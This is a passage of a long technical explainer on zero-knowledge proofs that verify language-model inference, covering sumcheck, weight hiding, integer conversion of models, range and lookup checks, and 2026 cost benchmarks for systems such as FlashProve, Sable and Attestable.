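The random value must be chosen after the prover has fixed h. Suppose a prover with the wrong C, whose value at (2, 3) is 106, knew in advance that the next random value would be 4. It could send h(X) = 40 + 26X, which passes the first test because h(0) + h(1) = 40 + 66 = 106, and the second because h(4) = 144, the value that the true matrices give. Deriving the random value from a hash of h's coefficients prevents this, since any change to h also changes the random value. In Solberg's system, a single proof draws about a million values this way.

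Some proof systems cannot use the transform because their verifier has to keep its random values secret. Qu and colleagues identify one such group for language models, based on a technique called VOLE, in which the prover and verifier exchange gigabytes of data. Sumcheck can use the transform because its random values can be public.

### Hiding the weights

Sumcheck on its own is not zero-knowledge. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) explains that the prover's messages reveal partial sums of the computation. In the example, a client who knew A could calculate that Ã(2, 0) = 5. Since g(0) = 40, the client could then deduce that B̃(0, 3) = 8, which means that −2 times the first weight plus 3 times the second is 8. Four independent equations of this kind would reveal all of B.

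The prover can hide g by adding a random polynomial, called a mask. Suppose it commits to s(X) = 200 + 7X + 5X² and announces that s(0) + s(1) = 412. The verifier draws a random multiplier, 2, and the prover sends g + 2s, which is 440 + 32X + 12X². This polynomial equals 440 at 0 and 484 at 1, and the verifier checks that these values add up to 100 + 2 × 412 = 924. Because the coefficients of s are random, the verifier learns nothing about g from the message beyond the sum it already knew. The random multiplier stops the prover from using the mask to cancel out an error in g.

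The values sent at the end, such as B̃(4, 3) = 16, would still leak information about the weights, so Benno and colleagues hide these as well. Their prover sends only commitments to its messages, then proves that the hidden values would pass the verifier's checks.

The commitment to the weights needs protection too, because every proof opens it again. FlashProve's commitment can hide the weights for at most 688,127 batches of requests, according to Solberg. Song's design, FlashProve-Next, removes this limit by moving the openings inside the proof, where fresh random values mask everything that depends on the weights.

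The verifier normally needs to know the model's architecture, even when the weights are masked. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) hides the architecture too, by having the prover make a second proof that it carried out the first one correctly. The prover's work still grows only with n² for each operation on n × n matrices.

### Why not use a general-purpose circuit?

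A developer could avoid most of these specialised methods by compiling the model into a circuit for an existing proof system. Tools such as ezkl and ZKML do this with Halo2, which arranges a computation as a large grid of numbers and checks rules that relate the cells. The developer can supply the model in a standard file format and doesn't have to design a new protocol.

Benno and colleagues point out that Halo2 has no built-in way to exploit the structure of a matrix product. A circuit that represents each of the 580 billion multiplications in the Qwen2.5-32B step needs a comparable number of cells, and the prover has to commit to them. With sumcheck, the prover commits to the weights once, when the provider releases the model, and to about 113 million outputs of the step, but not to the individual multiplications.

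Circuits can narrow this gap. A compiler could build Freivalds' check into the circuit, provided that the prover commits to the matrices before it learns the random vector. Another system, Bionetta, fixes the weights when it creates the circuit, so multiplying by them adds almost no work. But each set of weights needs its own setup, and the method doesn't help when both matrices vary, as in attention.

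Sumcheck-based provers have been much faster than general-purpose ones in measurements. Qu and colleagues proved a GPT-2 inference 185 times faster than ZKML did, though the matrix protocol accounts for only part of the gain because their system also handles the non-linear steps more efficiently. Benno and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose proofs at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation, while Solberg's sumcheck prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. Thaler also writes in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that the fastest known provers are based on sumcheck.

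Compilers are still easier to apply to an unfamiliar model, but that advantage is shrinking. Jolt Atlas, which Benno and colleagues built, accepts models in the same standard format as ezkl and uses sumcheck to prove their computations.

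## How are rounding, softmax and random sampling made provable?

Sumcheck and polynomial commitments work on whole numbers in a finite field, but language models normally calculate in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after almost every operation. Most proof systems therefore prove an integer version of the model instead. The conversion makes every rounding step, exponential and random draw checkable, but it reduces accuracy somewhat, and researchers disagree about whether a proof should be about the converted model.

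### Why ordinary inference is hard to prove

The order of additions affects a floating-point sum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart. 256 + 1 therefore rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Chips usually keep running totals at a higher precision, which makes such differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

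Graphics chips split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. The software chooses the split according to the size of the matrices, so on a server the order of additions depends on how many requests are processed together. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same prompts on unmodified inference software under varying conditions. The numbers for one request generally changed when other requests joined its batch, but the content of those requests had no effect. The numbers also differed between chip models and between major software versions. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave bit-identical results, even on different cards of the same model. The only true randomness came from a few routines for integer-quantized models, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

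If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small rounding error can reverse their order and lead the model to choose a different token. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer can then change too.

A floating-point computation can be reproduced exactly if the batch size and software versions are recorded. Cankaya showed this by writing software for an ordinary processor that predicts the results of several Nvidia chips bit for bit. But to prove that computation, a zkSNARK would have to check every rounding inside every sum, whereas a sum of whole numbers is exact and needs rounding only once. Nvidia's A100 adds eight bfloat16 products at a time and truncates the result, so a sum of 5,120 products involves 640 truncations. One matrix step in Qwen2.5-32B produces about 113 million such sums for a 4,096-token text, which means about 72 billion truncations. That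 is nearly as many as the 83 billion values that Solberg's prover commits to for the entire model.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

An integer model represents fractions as whole numbers with an agreed scale. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the activations passed between layers have ten fractional bits, so 1,024 stands for 1 and 1,536 stands for 1.5. These activations can range from about −8,192 to 8,192.

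For matrix products, Sable rounds activations and weights to integers between −127 and 127. It first divides each row of activations by its own power of two, so that the same 8 bits can cover large and small numbers. For a row with the values 300, −1,000 and 60, the smallest power of two that brings all three into range is 8, and dividing by 8 and rounding gives 38, −125 and 8. Each column of weights also has its own power of two. Because the scale is constant within a row or column, the prover can add up the products as plain integers and apply the combined scale at the end.

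A published program converts the original weights. It first rotates the activations with a random matrix, which spreads unusually large values over many positions without changing what the model computes. It then rounds the weights and chooses the remaining scales by running the model on 1,024 tokens of technical English. Converting Qwen2.5-32B takes less than four minutes on one GPU. Anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion, although different hardware may occasionally round a tie the other way.

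### Proving a rounding step

Division in a finite field gives an exact answer, not a rounded one. If p is 1,009, then 100 ÷ 16 = 763, because 16 × 763 leaves a remainder of 100. This is useless to a model that needs 100 ÷ 16 to be about 6. So the prover does the ordinary division itself and supplies the rounded answer c, and the proof checks that

0 ≤ 100 + 8 − 16c < 16

The middle expression is 28 for c = 5, 12 for c = 6, and −4 for c = 7, so only c = 6 passes. A test that a number lies between two bounds is called a range check.

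*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses the same idea for square roots in an integer version of DeepSeek-V3. Language models repeatedly normalize their activations by dividing them by the square root of the average of their squares. The prover supplies this root, and the proof checks it without calculating a square root. For the activations 3, 4, 5 and 6, the squares add up to 86. To show the average, the prover supplies the quotient 21 and the remainder 2, and the proof checks that 86 = 21 × 4 + 2. The prover also supplies 4 as the root, and the proof checks that 4² ≤ 21 + 1 < 5². The extra 1 prevents division by zero.

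### Wrap-around

A range check can accept a wrong answer because arithmetic in a finite field keeps only remainders modulo p. With p = 1,009, suppose the prover claims that 100 ÷ 16 rounds to 69. Then 100 + 8 − 16 × 69 = −996, which equals 13 in the field, and the false answer passes because 13 lies between 0 and 15. A second range check can prevent this by requiring the claimed answer c to lie between, say, 0 and 31, where only the correct answer, 6, passes the first check.

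Sable's prime, p, is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.13 billion, which leaves little room for large values. A dot product of 2¹⁵ pairs of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, and the denominator of a softmax over 2²⁰ tokens can reach 2³⁰. Multiplying either by 4 could take it past p. Solberg therefore sets bounds for every step so that both sides of each equation stay below p. The prover also splits long sums. In attention, for example, it adds contributions in blocks of 4,096 tokens so that no partial sum exceeds 2²⁹.

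Omitting one of these bounds can let a false computation pass verification. During development, a randomized search found false values that Sable's checks could have accepted, and Solberg added a bound to exclude them. A different bound excludes a forgery that, in a test on a small model, would have changed every token of the reply.

Earlier systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT avoid the problem by using fields of around 256 bits, in which any intermediate value fits. Solberg uses a small field, which is faster but requires the extra checks.

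### Lookup arguments

Lookup arguments handle both range checks and functions such as the exponential. For a range check, a fixed table contains all the allowed numbers, such as 0 to 15. For a function, each row of the table contains an input and its output, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 6 and the prover looks up 2, 5 and 2. It commits to these values and to the number of times it used each row. The verifier then draws a random number Z, and the proof checks that

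1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each row used, multiplied by that row's count. At Z = 10, both sides equal 0.45. If the prover had looked up 9, the left side would include 1/(Z − 9), and no set of counts could make the two sides agree except at a few values of Z. For tables with several columns, random multipliers first combine each row into a single number. The prover proves both sums with the GKR protocol, so the verifier doesn't have to add up the fractions itself.

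Wrap-around could hide false lookups here too. If the prover looked up the false value 9 exactly p times, those fractions would add up to p/(Z − 9), which is zero in the field. A proof for a 16,384-token text in Qwen2.5-32B involves about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg divides them into chunks of at most 2³⁰ lookups, each with its own counts, so no chunk has enough lookups to wrap around.

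### Softmax and activation functions

In attention, the model scores each token against itself and the tokens before it, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Sable's integer version works as follows:

1. Find the highest score and subtract each score from it. This doesn't affect the final weights, and it makes every difference zero or positive.
2. Look up each difference in an exponential table, whose entries are whole numbers from 0 to 1,024.
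3. Add up the entries to get the denominator.
4. Use the entries to form a weighted sum of the tokens' values, then multiply it by a number from a table of reciprocals, which replaces division by the denominator.

For scores of 3, 2 and 1, the differences are 0, 1 and 2, and the table entries are 1,024, 377 and 139. They add up to 1,540, so the weights are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which match the exact softmax to one decimal place.

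The table also helps prove that the claimed maximum is correct. It has no negative inputs, so a prover that claimed too low a maximum would need a row that doesn't exist. To rule out a maximum that is too high, the proof shows that the claimed maximum is the score of an actual token.

SiLU, the activation function between the matrix products in these models, has its own table, as does the reciprocal square root that Sable uses for normalization. A provider that altered the tables would in effect be running a different model, so the client checks them against a published hash. Solberg calculates entries close to a rounding boundary with 60-digit arithmetic so that every computer generates the same tables.

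### Making random sampling checkable

In Sable, every random draw follows from the seed, which the provider can't choose because it depends on the client's random number. For each position in the reply, a hash of the seed and the position gives a number u from 0 to 2³⁰ − 1.

Suppose there are three candidate tokens, and an exponential table gives them weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, for a total of 7,168. The first token covers the numbers from 0 to 4,095, the second those from 4,096 to 6,143, and the third the rest. If u is 70% of the way through its range, the draw is 70% of 7,168, or 5,017 after rounding down, so the second token is chosen. The proof shows that the weights come from the table, that the total is right and that the draw falls in the chosen token's interval. The product of u and the total can be almost 2⁶⁰, so the prover multiplies them in 10-bit pieces, as in long multiplication.

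For greedy decoding, the proof shows that no token scored higher than the chosen one, using one range check for each of the 152,064 vocabulary entries. Ties go to the entry that comes first.

Sable's sampling differs slightly from ordinary sampling, because tokens less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one get a weight of zero and can never appear. A provider could refuse to answer until a client's random number produced a reply the provider liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. FlashProve does not check sampling. By default, each of its proofs covers a single token, the greedy choice after a stretch of text.

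### What the conversion costs in quality

Solberg compared three of Sable's integer models with the 16-bit originals.

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Same greedy token | MMLU, original and integer | GSM8K, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

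Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, in this case Wikipedia articles. The original Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity of 5.15, meaning it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.15 equally likely tokens. The integer version has a perplexity of 5.58. Perplexity is a sensitive test for damage to a model, but users don't experience it directly.

The share of identical greedy tokens indicates how soon two replies would diverge. If disagreements were independent, only about 23% of ten-token passages from the original and integer versions of Qwen2.5-32B would match. However, the integer version's top choice was the actual next token 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the original, so most disagreements are probably between two plausible continuations.

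The two benchmarks are closer to what a user cares about. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. The integer models score 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals on MMLU, and 0.6 to 1.7 points lower on GSM8K. Solberg attributes most of Qwen3-32B's loss on GSM8K to a change of style. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, and those answers were less often correct.

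These losses are larger than those from ordinary 8-bit quantization. Two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B increase perplexity by 0.7% and 1.6% and lose at most 0.2 points on MMLU. In Sable's version, about 37% of the perplexity gap comes from storing queries and keys, the numbers that determine attention scores, in 8 bits. Using 12 bits would remove this part of the gap, but Solberg estimates that it would increase proving time by 30% for a 4,096-token text and 68% for a 16,384-token one. For the Qwen3 models, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 23% of the gap in one case and 53% in the other, without increasing the computation needed for the proof.

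FlashProve's integer model picks a different greedy token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Both figures are lower than Sable's, but they were measured on a different and much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg notes that Anthropic ran no task benchmarks, so it is unclear how many more questions the integer model would get wrong.

### Which model should the proof cover?

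Solberg argues that a provider should serve the integer model itself. The reply and the proof then come from the same computation, so they agree exactly. The proof doesn't show that the integer model is close to the original, so the provider should also publish the integer model's accuracy. For a single request, Solberg's software for serving the integer model generated 27.5 tokens per second, against 25.3 for a standard 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it generated text 79% as fast as the floating-point version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

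Song objects that commercial providers don't run integer models. If a provider answers in floating point and then tries to prove the reply with an integer model, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider will be unable to produce a proof. FlashProve's figures suggest that under an exact check, this would happen to nearly every long reply. At a disagreement rate of 6.8% per token, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout, assuming independent errors. The rate may be lower on a model's own replies, which are more predictable to it than Wikipedia text, but even at a tenth of that rate, about half of the replies would fail. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token by a looser criterion than greedy choice, which makes failures less likely but also proves less.

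This objection doesn't apply to a provider that serves the integer model. But it does mean that a provider can't keep its usual software and just add exact integer proofs afterward.

Song's second argument is that a missing proof can reveal secrets. A client can see whether a proof arrives, and under strict zero knowledge even that must not depend on hidden values. Suppose rounding differences make one reply in 2²⁰ (about a million) unprovable. Which reply fails depends on the hidden activations. Suppose also that an attacker knows the secret weights are one of two candidates, and that only one of them ever causes failures. If the model uses that candidate, the attacker has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in 2²⁰ requests.

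The argument is correct as a matter of definition, but the leak would usually be small, since a million replies reveal far more about a model than one missing proof. The leak would be more serious if attackers could find prompts that often caused failures. Song also warns that failures could reveal information about other clients, because rounding depends on the batch. Cankaya's experiments suggest that they would reveal only the number of requests in the batch, since the requests' content had no effect.

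Serving an integer model removes nearly all such failures. The remaining ones occur because Sable's integer function is undefined if certain intermediate values leave their allowed ranges, and the prover then has to stop. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to trigger one, though someone who knew the weights might be able to construct one. This is a minor problem for an open-weight model, because the weights are public and the client can run the integer model to confirm that the prover really had to stop. A closed-weight provider would need a function that is defined for every input. Solberg has already extended the function to cover nine rare tokens that would otherwise have caused failures in the Qwen3 models.

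Song's own design, FlashProve-Next, proves statements about the floating-point computation instead. The provider commits in advance to a maximum rounding error for each kind of operation. The server records the inputs and outputs of its operations. The proof then recalculates an operation from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the allowed error. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. The method also works with ordinary serving software and random sampling.

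An honest provider can then always produce a proof if its chips and software stay within the promised error limits. Song found no violations in about 3.8 million checks on five models, but other measurements contradicted the assumption in one configuration. If a server exceeded a limit on a live request, the proof would fail and the leak would return.

The tolerance also lets a dishonest provider favor one token over another when both are consistent with the allowed errors. Song estimates that the provider could shift a token's weight by about 0.25% at ordinary sampling settings if the server calculates the final scores in 32-bit precision, but by 8% or more in 16-bit precision, so FlashProve-Next requires 32 bits. Song accepts the remaining risk because this manipulation saves the provider no computation. That may be good enough for a client worried that the provider will substitute a model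 that takes less computation. A client worried about deliberate tampering with the wording of a reply would be better off with an exact proof, which requires a provider that serves the integer model.

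## How much does it cost to prove a reply in 2026?

In late 2026, one GPU can prove a request of one to four thousand tokens to a large language model in about one to four minutes. Making the proof takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model. Six quantities determine what this costs the provider and the client:

- Proving time is how long the prover takes to make a proof. For systems that prove many requests at once, developers usually report tokens per second, counting the prompt as well as the reply.
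- Proving overhead is the computing time of making a proof divided by that of ordinary inference on the same tokens.
- Prover memory includes the GPU's own memory and the main memory of the computer that hosts it.
- Proof size is the amount of data that the client downloads with each reply.
- Checking time is how long the client's computer takes to verify the proof.
- One-off setup is work that the provider does once per model, such as committing to the weights.

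### Early results, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 *Cost of Intelligence* benchmarks covered networks far smaller than any modern language model. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, one network took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove. The benchmark paper said proving took around 1,000 times as long as running the network, but noze points out that these two timings give a ratio of 75.

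In 2024, zkLLM extended proofs to models large enough for a chatbot. It used sumcheck for the matrix products, a new lookup argument for the other operations and a special protocol for attention. Solberg reports that proving a 2,048-token pass through LLaMA-2-13B took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but the provider had to do this only once.

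The zkGPT system followed in 2025 and proved GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, in 21.8 seconds. zkLLM took 15.8 seconds for the same model, but zkGPT ran on a 16-core processor without a GPU.

These timings may not reflect how long it takes to prove a full reply. Gailly and colleagues say that zkGPT is a partial implementation that covers a single token, and that zkLLM focuses on particular parts of the computation, such as softmax.

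Larger models were still far too slow to prove on an ordinary processor. noze cites a 2025 paper by Xie, Lu and colleagues in which proving Llama-3 8B took 150 seconds per token on a single core. At that rate, a thousand-token reply would take more than 41 hours to prove.

### Whole replies and separate layers

DeepProve, built by Gailly and colleagues, covers every token the model generates. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, which they report is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. A 500-token text from GPT-2 therefore takes about three minutes to prove. The client needs 1 to 3.7 seconds to check the proof. Sharing the work among several machines raises the speed to up to 1,855 tokens per minute and reduces the memory each machine needs.

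*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer. The provider runs the model and commits to the activations that pass from each layer to the next. Each proof shows that one layer turns its committed input into its committed output, so the provider can prove all the layers in parallel. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. For a 12-layer model such as the smallest GPT-2, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes.

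Wang measured proving times only for layers narrower than GPT-2's. A layer's width is the number of activations it passes on for each token, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2. On a single processor, a complete layer took 6.1 seconds to prove at a width of 16 and 94.2 seconds at a width of 128. At a width of 256, attention alone took 184 seconds, and proving the complete layer required more than the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. Setup for attention at that width took another 17 minutes, though the provider can reuse it for later requests.

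The NanoZK figures for GPT-2 itself are projections. Wang expects proving one layer to take about 68 seconds on a GPU. All 12 layers would take about 14 minutes in sequence, or two minutes on 12 GPUs. Wang assumes that a GPU performs the main cryptographic operation 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU, and that the 12 GPUs do not slow each other down. When Wang proved the layers in parallel on the CPU, proving was only 2.66 times faster because the processes competed for the same cache.

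*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the model into individual operations. Each type of operation has its own proof protocol, and developers can combine these protocols to suit different architectures. The paper reports smaller proofs that take less computation to check than those of earlier systems, and speeds competitive with those of interactive protocols.

### A 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU

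FlashProve works with a much larger model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one Nvidia H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. This speed counts every token the prover processes, although by default each proof certifies only one token.

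Three design choices make this possible. The first is that the prover works only on the experts each token used, so its work grows with the 17 billion active weights instead of all 400 billion. A dense model of the same total size would use every weight for every token, so the prover would have to cover more than 20 times as many multiplications by weights.

Because the prover works on finished text, it can also combine several requests in a batch. Razzaq (2026) gives speeds for different batch sizes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. A single request runs at 17.4 tokens per second, or about 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens, the longest text that FlashProve accepts. A batch of 24 of these requests runs at 111 tokens per second and takes 221 to 226 seconds. Batching reduces the GPU time per request from 59 seconds to about nine, but each client waits nearly four minutes for a proof. A batch of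 64 is only 11% faster per token and, according to Anthropic's performance guide, is unreliable on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

At 4 bits per weight, Maverick takes up about 200 gigabytes, two and a half times the H100's memory. So the prover keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time. This requires about 290 gigabytes of main memory according to Pogorelec, or 260 according to Solberg.

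Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests, so it adds about 0.15 milliseconds to each.

The client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and an 18.78-megabyte proof with each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so using more threads helps very little. A client that made a thousand such requests a day would download about 19 gigabytes of proofs and need nearly six hours to check them on one thread.

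FlashProve includes a C++ verifier for everyday use and a slower reference verifier written in Lean. The developers also used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

To measure the overhead, Anthropic ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as vLLM across the runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A provider proving every reply would therefore need at least 72 GPUs making proofs for each GPU serving clients.

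These ratios also imply that each GPU running vLLM handled about 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. At that rate, running the model on a 1,024-token request takes about an eighth of a second of one GPU's time, far less than the 17 seconds the client needs for the check. However, the client can run the check on an ordinary processor, without GPUs or the model's weights.

### Longer texts on a dense model

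Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, tested Sable on longer texts and mainly on dense models. On one RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token text for Qwen2.5-32B, consisting of a prompt of random tokens and 16 generated ones. A prompt from Wikipedia took 92.3 seconds, as did a version with random sampling instead of greedy decoding. The times are close because the prover does the same work whatever the text contains.

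At a rental price of 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, the proof costs 6.4 cents. Sable's serving software runs the integer model on the same text in 1.86 seconds, which costs about 0.13 cents, so the proof costs about 50 times as much as running the model.

Longer texts and batches have slightly lower overheads. Proving four 4,096-token texts together takes 253 seconds, with an overhead of 45, and the price falls to 4.4 cents per text because the prover shares the work on the weights among them. A single 16,384-token text takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents, with an overhead of 41. Eight 4,096-token texts, or one 32,768-token text, would need more GPU memory than the card has. For one 4,096-token text, the prover uses about 40 gigabytes of GPU memory and 108 gigabytes of main memory.

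The proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token. In timings of individual layers, about 17% of the time went to committing to intermediate values, 64% to the sumchecks and lookup arguments, and 19% to opening the commitments.

Much of the engineering in Sable is meant to keep the GPU busy. Each sumcheck round has to wait for a new Fiat–Shamir hash. Sable calculates these hashes on the GPU, which would otherwise have to wait for the CPU thousands of times per layer. The model's middle layers all have the same shape, so Sable records the GPU's instructions for one of them and replays them for the others. This cut the time of an earlier version from 133 to 106 seconds.

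It may still be possible to make proving faster. Solberg had used the GPU's theoretical speed to predict that the 4,096-token proof would take 37.7 seconds, give or take a factor of two. It actually took about 2.5 times as long, partly because each layer involves about 3,800 tiny sumcheck rounds, which take 12 to 18 microseconds each no matter how little they calculate.

The client has to download a proof of 134.8 MiB (141 MB), which is not zero-knowledge and is more than seven times the size of FlashProve's. More than half of the proof is committed values that the verifier checks at random positions. Verification takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Most of that time goes to slow Python code and hashing, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would need only a few seconds.

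Solberg plans to shrink the proof through recursion, which means making a second, shorter proof that the verifier would accept the original. The first stage might add about 10% to the proving time, and later stages would also provide zero knowledge. The only component that exists so far is the one that proves the verifier's hashing.

Sable benefits less than FlashProve from a mixture of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token, about a tenth as many as the dense Qwen3-32B, but proving 4,096 tokens takes only 30% less time (84.7 seconds instead of 121.8). Solberg attributes this partly to attention, which takes the same work however many experts a token uses, and partly to the weight commitment, which covers every expert.

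### Attestable's smaller proofs

In August 2026 the start-up Attestable published figures for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model about the size of Qwen2.5-32B. noze reports that its system proved one 16,000-token text at 53 tokens per second on a single H100, and four 4,000-token texts at 77 tokens per second. Sable's times for similar texts, on a different GPU, correspond to 41 and 65 tokens per second.

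The difference is much larger for the client. Attestable's proofs take up 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a processor can check them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take up 134.8 to 345.7 MiB. If these figures hold up, a client could download and check an Attestable proof with little noticeable delay.

Outsiders could not confirm Attestable's claims when noze reviewed the launch on 12 August. Attestable had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, the prover's memory use, or software for repeating the tests. The soundness analysis matters because checking fewer random positions makes proofs smaller but also makes cheating easier. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, close to Sable's 103, but has not published the parameters behind that number.

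Attestable describes its results as early, with improvements expected. The system accepts at most about 16,000 tokens. It rounds the inputs of matrix products to 8-bit integers, as Sable does, but proves operations such as softmax in floating point.

### Comparing the figures

To compare provers on models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. By this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token in 2024. FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B. Proving time by this measure has fallen about fiftyfold in two years, partly because of better hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100.

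Sable's 4,096-token proof costs about 16 dollars per million tokens. FlashProve's batches would cost about 6 dollars per million if an H100 rented for the same hourly price. FlashProve also hides the weights, but its texts are short enough that attention accounts for little of the work.

The table gives measured results only. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed | Overhead | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
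|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2.6 tokens/s | – | – | – | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 16-core processor | 21.8 s per proof | – | 101 KB | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | – | 2.9 tokens/s | – | – | 1–3.7 s | Yes |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of width 128 | One processor | 94 s per layer | – | 5.7 KB | – | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 110 tokens/s | 72–94 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
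| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 tokens/s | 50 | 141 MB | 18.8 s | No |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 53–77 tokens/s | – | 4.6–8.3 MB | 0.16–0.65 s | Claimed |

The overheads of FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable because they have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with standard serving software on a busy eight-GPU server, whereas Sable's overhead of 50 is relative to its own integer software. Sable's overhead is about 90 relative to SGLang, another standard serving program, running Qwen2.5-32B in 8-bit floating point.

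A slow baseline can make a prover look efficient. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's overhead is only 17, mainly because its serving software takes 201 milliseconds per generated token, about five times as long as for the dense Qwen3-32B. The overhead is 41 if the comparison covers only processing a 4,096-token prompt.

A longer reply also lowers the ratio of proving time to inference time, because a model takes far longer to generate a token than to process one in the prompt, while the prover takes about the same time for either. Only 16 of the 4,096 tokens in Sable's test were generated. If the model had generated 512 of them at the same 37 milliseconds each, ordinary inference would have taken about 20 seconds. The proof would still have taken about 92 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, so the ratio would have been less than five.

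## Can a proof certify accuracy or fairness as well as identity?

A provider can prove that a committed model reached a stated score on a stated set of questions, or that its decisions met a numerical definition of fairness. Proving a score on a multiple-choice test takes little computation compared with proving every reply. The value of the proof depends mainly on who chose the questions and when, because a provider that knows them in advance can train a model to pass.

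### How to prove a test score

South and colleagues built the attestation system in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* on ezkl, the Halo2 compiler. The developer of a model takes four steps:

1. It exports the model in a standard file format, and ezkl produces a circuit, a proving key and a verifying key. The circuit also hashes the weights.
2. It runs the model on every test item in the ordinary way, then rounds the inputs and outputs to the whole numbers that the circuit uses. Rounding can change an output by a few percent, so the developer checks the effect on the score before paying for any proofs.
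3. It makes one proof per item. Each proof reveals the output and the hash of the weights, but not the weights.
4. It combines the proofs into an attestation and publishes it.

The simplest way to combine the proofs is to put them in one bundle. Anyone can then calculate the score and look for problems the developer didn't report, such as a face recognition model that does worse on some groups of people. But the bundle reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the developer can make a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the outputs give the stated score. This hides the outputs but takes more computation, and someone has to audit the scoring code.

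South and colleagues tested small models of many kinds. The table shows what one proof took for five of them.

| Model | Weights | Proving time | Proving key | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 21 KB | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 15 KB | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 41 KB | 0.10 s |
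| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB | 1.9 MB | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s |

The resources a proof requires depend on how many operations the model performs, not directly on how many weights it has. nanoGPT has a quarter of the image generator's weights but performs four times as many operations. The proving key has to fit in memory, which limited model size more than anything else.

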